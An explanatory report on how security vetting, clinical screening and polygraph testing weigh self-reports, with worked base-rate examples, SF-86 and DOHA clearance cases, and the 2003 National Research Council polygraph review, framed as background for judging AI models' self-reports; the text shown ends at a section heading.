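# How human institutions weigh self-reports in vetting, clinical assessment and lie detection, and what carries over to AI models

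## What a self-report is and how its added value is measured

A self-report is what a person says about their own past, state, intentions or dispositions. Many institutions depend on self-reports. Security agencies ask applicants about debts and drug use, clinicians ask patients about suicidal thoughts, aviation regulators ask pilots about their mental health, and courts hear offenders' accounts of what they did. Psychologists and epidemiologists have compared many of these answers with records, tests and later behavior, which gives a fair amount of evidence on how far to believe them. More recently, people have begun asking AI models about their own goals and conduct, and the models' developers have to decide how far to believe the answers.

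In all these settings, the subject often knows the answer better than anyone else but often has a reason to distort it. A soldier might hide depression in order to deploy, or invent it in order to stay home. The interviewees in *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders*, a study of the UK armed forces, worried that some personnel might mask their symptoms and that others might give misleading answers that produce false alarms. Ignoring the subject would mean losing what is often the best-informed source, so the assessor has to decide how far a given answer should move their estimate.

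### What people report on, and how they get it wrong

How much the subject knows, and how well an assessor can check the answer, depends on what the question is about. A past act, such as using cocaine or missing a loan payment, may have left traces, so an assessor can sometimes check the report. Present states like pain or low mood leave fewer traces. Clinicians diagnose them largely from what patients say, so the diagnosis is not a fully independent check on the patient's report. People can also state an intention honestly and later abandon it, so their later behavior is an imperfect test of whether the statement was true.

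The subject loses much of the advantage when reporting dispositions, meaning how they tend to act or would act under temptation. People infer their own tendencies partly from their past conduct. Their acquaintances do the same, and usually have less stake in a flattering answer. According to *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective*, a study of children's behavioral problems, the combined judgment of several people who know someone well is the most reliable source on that person's psychological characteristics, better than self-ratings or any single informant.

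A false answer is a lie only if the person knows the truth and means to mislead. People also give false answers because they forget, misunderstand the question, or lack the self-knowledge it calls for. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) illustrates the lack of self-knowledge. It asked 221 younger and 109 older adults how good they were at spotting lies, then tested them on videos of people describing a picture. Both groups overrated themselves and performed at around chance, but nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead anyone. The distinction matters because a penalty for false statements may deter a liar, but it cannot restore a forgotten date or give people self-knowledge they lack.

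### The basic terms

To measure how good the answers are, researchers compare each report with a criterion, which is an independent fact or later outcome. The base rate is the share of the group that has the trait or will show the behavior. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a question or test identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from people whose true status the researcher already knows. An assessor knows a person's answer but not their status, and so needs the positive predictive value, the share of those picked out who are true cases. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a methodological article on how people confuse these quantities, cites one author's verdict that sensitivity and specificity have no practical use for estimating an individual patient's chance of disease. That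 goes a little far, because although neither figure is enough alone, anyone who also knows the base rate can calculate the predictive value from the two together.

Medical researchers generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with the base rate, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. Assuming this stability is often reasonable for a blood test but poor for a self-report, because the share of true cases who say yes depends on what will happen to them if they do.

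### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An agency screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have a trait that it wants to find, a base rate of 5 percent. When the agency asks, 40 percent of the 50 admit to the trait, which makes 20 people. Of the other 950, 1 percent wrongly say yes, or 9.5 people on average. The agency therefore hears 29.5 admissions, of which 20 are true:

positive predictive value = 20 / (20 + 9.5) ≈ 68 percent

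The remaining 970.5 people deny the trait, and 30 of them (about 3 percent) have it. An admission therefore raises the estimate from 5 percent to 68 percent, while a denial lowers it only to about 3 percent.

A yes is much more informative than a no because people with the trait are 40 times as likely as the others to say yes (40 percent against 1), while most people in both groups say no (60 percent against 99). The agency starts with odds of 1 to 19 that a person has the trait. A yes multiplies those odds by 40, giving 40 to 19, and a no multiplies them by 60/99, giving roughly 1 to 31.

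Now suppose that people who admit the trait lose the job, and that only 10 percent of those who have it still admit it. The table shows two versions of this case, and another case in which people answer as they did originally but the trait is rarer.

| Invented case | True admissions | Mistaken admissions | Chance of the trait after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 68% | 3.1% |
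| Admitting is costly, mistakes continue | 5 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 34% | 4.6% |
| Admitting is costly, mistakes fall equally | 5 of 50 | 2.4 of 950 | 68% | 4.5% |
| Original habits, rarer trait | 2 of 5 | 10 of 995 | 17% | 0.3% |

Either way, the penalty makes a denial nearly uninformative, leaving the agency's estimate close to the 5 percent it started from. The penalty makes an admission stronger evidence only if it deters false admissions more than true ones, and it may not. It won't stop someone who misreads the question, because they don't know they are admitting anything, but it may well deter someone who is unsure and would otherwise have said yes to be safe.

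The last row shows the effect of the base rate. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* illustrates the same effect with a breathalyzer. When fewer drivers have been drinking, there are fewer true positives and more false positives, so a positive result is weaker evidence that a driver has been drinking. The table of 10,000 employees in the debate over polygraph screening uses the same arithmetic.

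### Two military cases

Real figures can come close to the invented ones. The US military asks deploying troops, on a required health questionnaire, whether they have sought mental health counseling or care in the past year. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, compared the answers of 11,179 service members bound for Afghanistan with their medical records. The records showed a recent mental health diagnosis for 465 of them, or 4.2 percent. Only 224 of the 465 answered yes, a sensitivity of 48.2 percent.

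The odds of saying yes were nonetheless 41.8 times as high for people with a diagnosis as for those without. That ratio implies about 233 yes answers among the 10,714 people without a diagnosis. On these figures, a yes raised the chance of a recorded diagnosis from 4.2 percent to about 49 percent, and a no lowered it to a little over 2 percent.

The diagnoses Nevin counted did not quite match what the question asked, so some of the 241 people who said no may have answered truthfully. The diagnoses included attention-deficit disorders, and a soldier who takes medication for one may not think of it as care for "mental health." The 233 yes answers may also have been true, since a person can seek counseling without receiving a diagnosis. The cohort included only people who had deployed, so it missed anyone kept at home because they had answered yes, and the true sensitivity may have been higher.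 Of the seven people with available forms whose main diagnosis came from a hospital stay, six said yes.

*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) came closer to isolating how the possible consequences of admitting symptoms affect what people report. The researchers surveyed 611 British personnel in Iraq in early 2009, alternately handing out two versions of a questionnaire, one anonymous and one asking for name, service number and address. On the anonymous form, 4.8 percent reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7 percent on the named form. If the anonymous rate is near the truth, the named form picked up only about a third of the cases.

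Those percentages represent only 15 people against 5, and the plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.6. For common mental disorders such as anxiety and depression, the difference (22.9 percent against 18.1) could have been due to chance. Fear and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that soldiers may see PTSD as the greater sign of weakness. But the named form carried very little real risk, because the researchers had promised that commanders would see nothing and that nobody would be referred for care. A form used to decide whether someone deploys comes with no such promise, so its effect on candor could easily be larger.

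### What an answer adds to the file

Incremental validity is how much a source improves prediction beyond what the other available sources already give. A question can have decent sensitivity and still be useless to an assessor who already has the information. Suppose, in the invented example, that a records check finds 25 of the 50 people with the trait, and that 20 of the 50 admit it when asked, so the question's sensitivity is 40 percent. If the records check already found all 20, asking adds no new cases. If it missed 10 of them, asking raises the total from 25 to 35.

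Of the yes answers from Nevin's soldiers, 224 matched a diagnosis in the medical database and were therefore redundant for a commander with access to it. Any new information was in the 233 yes answers with no matching diagnosis, which the comparison with records counts as errors. Nevin recommended having software search the health records directly.

Researchers usually test incremental validity in steps. They first predict an outcome, called the criterion, from the sources already in use, then check whether adding the new source improves the prediction. *Validating the Screening Scale of Pedophilic Crime Scene Behavior* describes this procedure for a new diagnostic scale, which had to improve on an older one to be worth using. What a source adds depends on which outcome is being predicted and where the data on that outcome came from. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant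 ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* started with prisoners' own accounts of their boldness, meanness and disinhibition, then added ratings by people who knew them. The ratings improved the prediction of self-reported hopelessness and substance problems, but not of how often or in how many ways the prisoners had harmed themselves. They also improved the prediction of every outcome that informants had rated, though this is weaker evidence if the same informants supplied both the ratings and the outcomes.

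### Why institutions do not simply read faces

Without training or special aids, people are only slightly better than chance at telling whether someone is lying, so interviewers need other ways to check self-reports. American judges nonetheless instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanor and manner of testifying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 participants. Most participants watched strangers make short statements, typically under a minute long, about half of which were lies. Overall, participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies.

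At these rates, an interviewer's impression adds little in the invented example. If all 30 people who falsely deny the trait are lying, and the interviewer judges every denial, the interviewer will suspect about 14 of the liars and about 367 of the roughly 940 honest people. A suspected person then has a 3.7 percent chance of having the trait, compared with 3.1 percent for everyone who denies it.

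Seeing a speaker's face does almost nothing to help people detect lies. People who watched video without sound scored 50.5 percent, and those who saw only the face could not tell lies from truths. In 19 studies that gave the same statements to laypeople and to experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, the experts did no better. People with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, which is more troubling for vetting because every applicant for a clearance has that motive. Some samples of participants did much better than average, the best reaching 73 percent, but Bond and DePaulo attribute such results mainly to chance in small studies.

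Newer results are no better. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people judged true and invented accounts of bad experiences. They recognized 59 percent of the truths and 38 percent of the lies, an average slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On a ten-point credibility scale, they rated the lies 6.05 and the truths 5.95. It made no difference whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript. Part of the reason is that few signs distinguish lies from truths. The paper cites an earlier review of 158 supposed signs of lying, nearly three quarters of which had no relation to it.

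Assessors are more accurate when they use structured methods, such as strategic questioning or scoring what a person says for features like detail. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) puts human accuracy with these methods at around 70 percent. Even if assessors correctly judged 70 percent of both lies and truths, about 93 of every 100 people under suspicion in the invented example would be honest.

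Software has so far provided no easy solution. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which an AI model judged whether people were telling the truth. Its best accuracy was 57.7 percent, though the model, Google's gemini-1.5-flash, is now several generations old. A better detector would still have to overcome people's reluctance to accept its verdicts. When Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector, people departed further from the more confident verdicts, especially when these were accusations of lying. Their adjustments either made no difference to accuracy or reduced it.

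Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies later, through physical evidence or from somebody else. Bond and DePaulo cite a survey whose respondents described how they had discovered a lie. Few mentioned the liar's behavior at the time, and the discovery had taken days, weeks or months.

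## Requiring candor: sworn forms and penalties in security clearances

Since interviewers are poor at spotting lies, the US government makes people who need a security clearance answer questions in writing, threatens penalties for false answers, and then checks the answers against other evidence. A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. To apply for one, a person needs a federal agency or cleared contractor to sponsor them, usually after making a conditional job offer.

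### From questionnaire to decision

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes what happens next. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as past jobs, debts, arrests, foreign relatives and drug use. The agency runs initial database checks and may grant an interim clearance so that the applicant can start work. An investigator then collects records, talks to references and, for many positions, interviews the applicant about the questionnaire, especially any gaps and discrepancies. The investigator passes the file to an adjudicator, who decides whether the applicant is eligible. Applicants found eligible enter continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks, and update their questionnaire every five years.

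For decades, applicants for national security positions have filled out a questionnaire called Standard Form 86 (SF-86). On the form, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) warns them that officials may compare their answers with those on earlier SF-86s. It also warns that withholding or falsifying information can lead to dismissal, a ban from federal service, loss of clearance or prosecution. Answering is officially voluntary, but the government will not complete an investigation without the answers.

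The government is slowly introducing a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ). The White House budget office approved it in November 2023, and ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, later reported that the government expected full use by spring 2026. But the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95 percent of background investigations, only began its internal rollout that April. It collected a little over 300 of the new forms over the next three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The government now aims to use the PVQ for all vetting by September 2027. In the meantime, DCSA accepts either form from contractors making their five-year updates (DCSA, 2026).

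### Directive 4 and Guideline E

Adjudicators at every agency apply the standards in Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017). Each of its thirteen guidelines covers one source of risk, such as foreign influence, debt or drug use, and lists conditions that may disqualify a person and others that may mitigate the concern.

There is no scoring system. Adjudicators make an overall judgment of the "whole person," considering all reliable information, favorable and unfavorable. For any past conduct they weigh nine factors:

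- how serious it was
- the circumstances
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether it exposes them to pressure or blackmail
- how likely it is to happen again

Someone who smoked marijuana a few times in college can do well on most of these. But the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, which means against the applicant.

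Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers dishonesty. Refusing to cooperate or to give "full, frank, and truthful answers" normally leads to denial, so an applicant can't avoid an awkward question by staying silent. The disqualifying conditions include deliberately omitting, concealing or falsifying relevant facts on a security form, and deliberately misleading an investigator, an employer, or a health professional whose recommendation bears on the clearance.

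Honest mistakes do not count as falsification, so adjudicators have to infer intent from the circumstances. In a 2026 appeal at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which hears contested contractor cases, the applicant had used marijuana from about 2012 to March 2024 and left it off an application in April 2024. The applicant admitted the use but denied omitting it deliberately. It is hard to see how someone could forget roughly twelve years of use within a month or so of stopping, and the judge who first heard the case had denied eligibility.

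Applicants can mitigate a false answer by making prompt, good-faith efforts to correct it before anyone confronts them with the facts. The timing matters because a person who admits the truth only when an investigator produces the police report has shown little about their honesty. Bad advice can also mitigate a false answer if it came from a lawyer or someone responsible for advising on security processes, and the applicant cooperated fully once they knew what the rules required. An adjudicator may also overlook an offense that was minor, happened long ago or arose from unusual circumstances.

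Directive 4 gives several reasons for treating dishonesty so severely. Vetting depends on what applicants reveal, and a foreign intelligence service can use a hidden fault to blackmail them. The directive also suggests that lying during vetting may predict how someone will handle secrets. This is the weakest reason, because the directive cites no data for it, and a person who lies once to get a job may still be careful with documents.

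An agency can also grant a clearance with conditions when it thinks it can manage a specific risk. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article by Jones on a recruitment site's blog, cites a 2024 DCSA fact sheet that allows this for drug, alcohol, financial, sexual and criminal concerns but does not list personal conduct.

### The false-statement statute

Lying on the form can also be a federal crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. To convict someone of making a false statement, prosecutors must prove four things:

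- the person made a false statement, concealed a fact or used a false document
- the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision
- the matter fell within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government
- the person acted knowingly and willfully

The maximum penalty is a fine and five years in prison, or eight years if the offense involves terrorism or the matter relates to certain sex offenses. The statute does not require an oath, so a false statement on an ordinary signed form or in a remark to an investigator can violate it.

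A prosecutor has to prove all this beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas an adjudicator who still has doubts must decide against the applicant. For most applicants, the more realistic threat is therefore losing the clearance and the job that depends on it.

### Disclosed and concealed drug use

Two cases from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) suggest how much disclosure can matter. In case 18-01175, a 38-year-old software designer had used marijuana from November 2010 to May 2017, including his first two months at a defense contractor. He admitted this, the only allegation against him, and DOHA granted his clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 18-02181*, Murphy (2019) considered an applicant who had used marijuana infrequently and several years earlier. Murphy found the drug use mitigated but not the applicant's falsifications about it, and denied the clearance. The software designer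 succeeded despite heavier and more recent use, though he also had ulcerative colitis, a painful bowel disease, which may have won him some sympathy.

A lie can count against an applicant long after the conduct it concealed has stopped mattering. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00804*, Curry (2026) found that an applicant had mitigated the concerns about marijuana use, but not those about having falsified a form for a position of public trust ten years earlier.

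A voluntary confession may come too late to save a clearance. ClearanceJobsBlog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes a man who disclosed on his third SF-86, in 2024, that he had used marijuana three or four times between 2018 and 2021. A security official looked up his earlier forms, found that he had denied it, and revoked his clearance. The judge who heard his appeal considered the drug use minor and mitigated by time, so the problem was the concealment. The man had corrected the record before anyone confronted him, but not promptly. The revocation fits the guideline, but it gives anyone who has lied once a reason to keep lying.

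Outcomes varied in other 2026 decisions. LaFaye (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01248*, and Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00531*, each denied a clearance over personal conduct after finding the drug concerns mitigated. Hogan (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00528*, found both kinds of concern mitigated and granted a clearance. Applicants can't estimate their odds from these decisions, because DOHA hears only contested cases. Those cases leave out people who disclosed a minor fault and were cleared without a hearing, as well as people whose lies nobody discovered.

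### How often personal conduct appears in denials

No agency publishes a current denial rate for each guideline. According to Jones, the best official figures come from an October 2017 letter to Congress from the Defense Security Service, which was then responsible for contractor clearances. They cover 486 contractors whom DOHA had denied that year and who had earlier received a decision on an interim clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2018* (2018) counted the issues in 1,844 appeals against initial denials. Many cases in both sets involved several guidelines, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

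| Guideline | Denials in 2017 letter (486) | Appeals in 2018 (1,844) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 (78%) | 1,224 (66%) |
| Personal conduct | 102 (21%) | 501 (27%) |
| Drug involvement | 66 (14%) | 168 (9%) |
| Criminal conduct | 63 (13%) | 144 (8%) |
| Foreign influence | 33 (7%) | 234 (13%) |
| Psychological conditions | 2 (0.4%) | 4 (0.2%) |

Personal conduct is a distant second to money in both columns. That category, Guideline E, covers lying but also disruptive behavior at work, rule-breaking and association with criminals. Dishonesty seems to play a larger part in drug cases. Hakamaa, a former background investigator who reviewed DOHA's summaries of 627 appeals from 2025, found that drug denials usually involved either a failure to disclose or a stated intention to keep using drugs.

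The 2017 letter also reports that 165 of the 486 contractors had received interim clearances, and that 151 of those had problems that they had not disclosed and the initial checks had missed. This explains why they got interim clearances, but people often misread it as explaining why they lost their cases. There were only 102 personal conduct denials, so at least 49 of these 151 people lost on other grounds alone. Some of them may have left things out innocently, or their debts and arrests may have been enough without proof of a lie.

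### When the penalty deters

One contractor with an interim clearance had not disclosed a charge of felony rape of a child, which ended in a misdemeanor conviction. The initial FBI checks did not show the arrest, but an investigator later found it by checking with local police. If the local police had kept no record, the threat of five years in prison would not have revealed the arrest.

A simple calculation shows when lying pays. Suppose that an applicant who discloses a fault has a probability *d* of being denied. If the applicant hides it, the agency discovers it with probability *q* and then always denies the clearance. Losing the clearance costs the applicant *C*, and getting caught in a lie costs a further *F*. An applicant who cares only about these costs will hide the fault if

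*q* × (*C* + *F*) < *d* × *C*

If the extra penalty is as bad as losing the clearance, so that *F* equals *C*, an applicant does better by hiding a fault whenever *q* is less than half of *d*. For a minor fault with a 10 percent chance of denial, hiding is better only if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent. For a serious fault with a 90 percent chance of denial, hiding is better at any chance of discovery below 45 percent. The penalty therefore does more to encourage disclosure of faults that the agency would probably have forgiven than of those it most needs to know about.

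Deterrence depends on the applicant's own estimate of these probabilities. ClearanceJobsBlog describes a man who had admitted under polygraph examination to using marijuana in 2016 and 2019, then left it off another SF-86 in 2024. He explained at his appeal hearing that he had assumed nobody would check his earlier forms or the polygraph, so the evidence already in government files did not deter him. Fewer than half of Nevin's soldiers reported their diagnoses, which the military also had on file.

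### Making disclosure safer

The government can also encourage honesty by making the consequences of an admission less severe, which lowers *d*. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, tell applicants that past drug use does not automatically disqualify them and that hiding it can raise more serious concerns than the use itself. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law, so applicants must report using it even if their state allows it.

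The PVQ goes further by changing the questions. It has a separate section for marijuana, and most of its questions go back five years instead of seven or ten (ClearanceJobs, *Insider Threat, the PVQ and Security Clearance Legal Considerations*, 2024). Applicants no longer have to decide whether to admit some older conduct, but the agency no longer learns about it from those who would have been honest.

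Directive 4 forbids adjudicators to draw a negative inference from mental health counseling alone. The November 2016 revision of the SF-86 replaced the general question about treatment with questions about matters such as hospital stays, certain serious diagnoses and conditions that impair judgment. Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023) gives DCSA's count of 68 denials or revocations on psychological grounds alone since 2012, or 0.00115 percent of cases.

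That percentage makes disclosure look safer than it is, because most of the people in the denominator had no psychological issue to report. Jones gives more useful figures for 2012 to 2018, when 46,985 Defense Department cases involved a psychological issue. Twelve ended in denial or revocation on that ground alone, about 1 in 3,900. Another 380 ended that way because of a psychological concern combined with others, which brings the total to about 1 in 120. The risk is still low, and applicants who fear that therapy will end their career are probably overestimating it. But under the directive, failing to follow prescribed treatment counts against people with a condition that may impair their judgment, so someone who has stopped taking medication has more reason to worry.

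There is little evidence on whether any of these changes has made applicants more honest. The first PVQs came from people updating their forms, who already had positions to protect and earlier answers to stay consistent with, so we could learn little about new applicants from even a careful study of their answers. It is also unclear how many people the process drives away. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but it gives no number and blames delays and paperwork, not intrusive questions. DCSA plans to start surveying people about their experience of vetting in December 2027, but a survey of people in the process will miss anyone who decided not to apply.

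## Testing answers with a polygraph: accuracy and false alarms in screening

The penalty for lying on a security form deters only people who think the government might find out. For some positions, agencies try to raise the chance of detection by repeating questions while a polygraph records the person's bodily reactions. DCSA reports that its National Center for Credibility Assessment oversees 30 federal polygraph programs and trains their examiners in a course of at least 12 weeks. The Director of National Intelligence has issued a directive on polygraphs in vetting, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a sign that the tests would remain in use despite scientists' doubts.

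### How the tests work

A polygraph records changes in blood pressure, breathing and sweating on the palms (Washington Examiner, *What are polygraphs and why is the Trump administration using them?*, 2025). An examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions to judge whether they are lying. These reactions are not specific to lying, since fear, anger and anxiety about the test itself can also produce them. The examiner therefore has to choose questions that liars and honest people will react to differently, and there are two main ways to do this.

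In a comparison-question test, the examiner mixes relevant questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions about vaguer and more common misdeeds. If someone has stolen a laptop from an office, the relevant question is "Did you take the laptop?" and a comparison question might be "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" Most people have, and feel uneasy about denying it. In theory, an innocent person will worry more about the comparison question, while the thief will worry more about the laptop. The examiner scores the difference between the two reactions to allow for some people sweating more than others.

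But innocent people also know which question could lose them their job. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review focused on security screening, cites evidence that honest people may react the way liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already think they are guilty.

A concealed-information test checks for recognition instead. If the thief hid the laptop in a gym bag, the examiner might name five possible hiding places, including the gym bag. The thief should react most strongly to the gym bag. An innocent person, however nervous, has no reason to single it out, but has a one in five chance of reacting most to it by luck. If the examiner asks about three details of the theft, with five options each, the chance of an innocent person reacting most to the true item every time is 1 in 125, assuming the reactions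 are independent.

This design is sounder, but it works only when investigators know details of the crime that only the culprit would also know. An agency screening its employees for any past wrongdoing has no such details to ask about, so it has to use comparison questions.

### Why screening is harder than investigating one incident

A screening question such as "Have you ever had an unauthorized foreign contact?" is less clear than "Did you take the laptop?" because it could cover anything from meeting a spy to chatting with somebody at a conference. The National Research Council gives the example of an employee who leaves a classified computer without turning on its secure screen saver. When asked about security violations, that employee may not know whether the honest answer is yes or no. Another employee with the same lapse may not think of it, and the two may produce quite different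 polygraph charts. The examiner can explain what the question covers, but some doubt will remain unless the employee brings up whatever is worrying them.

The relevant questions in a screening test are also more like the comparison questions, since both ask about a person's past in general terms. This plausibly makes the two sets of reactions harder to tell apart.

Researchers also have trouble measuring the accuracy of screening tests because, when thousands of employees deny ever having disclosed a secret, nobody knows which of them are lying. In a mock theft, by contrast, researchers know who took the object. The National Research Council could not find stable agreement within the agencies on what counted as a successful test. The agencies seemed to judge the test sometimes by whether it detected major violations and sometimes by whether it led people to admit violations of any size.

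Testing job applicants also requires predicting how they will behave. Even if a polygraph correctly showed that someone had lied about using drugs, the agency would still have to show that people who lie about drug use are more likely to give away secrets. The Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two, let alone suitable evidence.

### What the 2003 review found

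The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In four of them, researchers followed the incident with general questions like those used in screening. Fifty of the 57 were laboratory studies, with a total of 3,099 examinations. The other seven used 582 tests from the files of police agencies and polygraph examiners.

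The Council compared studies using an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar will get a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field, and the middle half of all results fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Concealed-information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison-question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

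An index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 percent of verdicts are correct, because that percentage also depends on how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails and on how many of the people tested are lying. Across the studies in which about 10 percent of honest people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection," at least among people untrained in defeating them. On this evidence, polygraphs do better than the unaided observers in Bond and DePaulo's review.

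But the Council thought that even these figures were probably too high for real investigations. Laboratory volunteers take the test soon after a simple mock crime, from a well-trained examiner, and have little to lose. Field studies have a different bias, because researchers often rely on a confession to establish who was guilty, and people often confess because they have failed the test. If a thief passes, the police may move on to someone else and never learn the truth, so the examiner's mistake never enters the study. Examiners also tend to know something about the case beforehand, so some of their correct verdicts may be based more on other evidence than on the chart.

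A vetting agency already has the applicant's form, a set of records and perhaps an interview, so the more important question is how much the polygraph adds to them. The National Research Council found "essentially no evidence" on this added value, known as incremental validity.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening would involve, the Council imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it thought an agency could expect. The table shows the results at two thresholds for failing. The last two rows follow from the Council's numbers.

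| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The agency catches 8 of the 10 spies at the first threshold, but it has to investigate 1,606 people, about 200 for each spy caught. It has only 41 people to investigate at the second threshold, but 8 of the spies pass. Passing at the second threshold lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

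The second threshold gives the right result for more than 99.5 percent of employees, but an agency that declared everyone loyal without testing anyone would be right for 99.9 percent.

The agency can't solve this problem by choosing a better threshold, because the scores of spies and loyal employees overlap. Spies tend to have more suspicious scores, but the most anxious loyal employees will score worse than the calmest spies. Lowering the threshold to catch more calm spies also fails more anxious employees, and raising it to protect those employees lets more spies pass. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 5 spies would also fail about 350 loyal employees.

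Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, half of those who failed the test would be spies only if false alarms fell from 1,598 to 8. The agency would need a far more accurate test to achieve that and still catch 8 spies.

Agencies can keep failures low, and the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported very few at the time of the review. The Council pointed out that a program with so few failures must be missing most of the people who lie. Examinees may also be able to learn to alter their readings, and those who pose the most serious threats have the strongest reason to try.

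### The defenders' case

In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the professional body for polygraph examiners, published a meta-analysis of the techniques it regarded as validated. Excluding inconclusive results, it estimated accuracy at about 89 percent for tests on a single incident and 85 percent for tests covering several issues.

There are good reasons to discount these figures a little. The association represents people who make their living from the test, roughly one result in eight was inconclusive, and the association had to draw on the same kinds of laboratory and field studies whose biases had worried the Council. But the dispute over accuracy matters less for screening, because someone could accept the association's estimate in full and still oppose using the test to find spies. If the test gave the right result for 85 percent of liars and 85 percent of honest people, it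 would catch 8 or 9 of the spies among the Council's 10,000 employees and fail about 1,500 loyal employees.

Practitioners also argue that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because a real suspect has much more to fear from a relevant question than a student in a mock crime. This may be true of liars, but an innocent suspect also has more to fear from a false accusation, which could produce more false alarms. Two earlier meta-analyses found better accuracy when examinees were more motivated, but the National Research Council thought both were too limited to settle the matter. Only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the test, and that study was too small to be useful.

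A better argument for screening is that the polygraph can be useful even when it is inaccurate. People who believe in it may not apply, avoid breaking the rules, or make admissions during the test. The Council thought some such benefit was likely, although it had only anecdotes and indirect evidence. These benefits come from people's belief in the polygraph and are not evidence of whether a person who fails has lied.

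People have long disagreed about whether polygraph screening does more good than harm. Vance MacLaren wrote in the journal *Polygraph* that screening makes "a valuable contribution" to national security. In a 1999 report, senior scientists at Sandia, one of the Energy Department's own laboratories, said they believed that testing there would probably make the country less secure. A bibliography kept by the Federation of American Scientists quotes both.

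One defender of the polygraph, interviewed in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), concedes that it measures physiology and not truth, but calls it the only tool the United States really has for catching spies. That overlooks record checks and ordinary investigation. A fairer claim is that no other lie detector had clearly outperformed the polygraph when the Council looked, which is a reason to keep searching for a better one.

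The scientific dispute has progressed little since then. A former CIA officer writes in Defense One (2025) that assessments published in 2019 reached the same unfavorable conclusion as the 2003 review. In one of them, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated the Council's review of comparison-question tests and found that the quality of the research had hardly changed.

### What to do when someone fails

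Doctors can screen people with imperfect tests because a more accurate test, usually more expensive or invasive, is available for those who test positive. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

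This advice is sensible but expensive to follow, because at the Council's first threshold the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies. An investigation can also reach the wrong answer. In the meantime, loyal employees might leave or see their careers stall under suspicion. The Council also worried that officials might trust a pass too much and relax other precautions, a real danger because some spies have passed.

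Courts face the same difficulty when judging one person. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can tell whether a polygraph examiner has reached the right verdict in any one case.

### The Pentagon's leak inquiry

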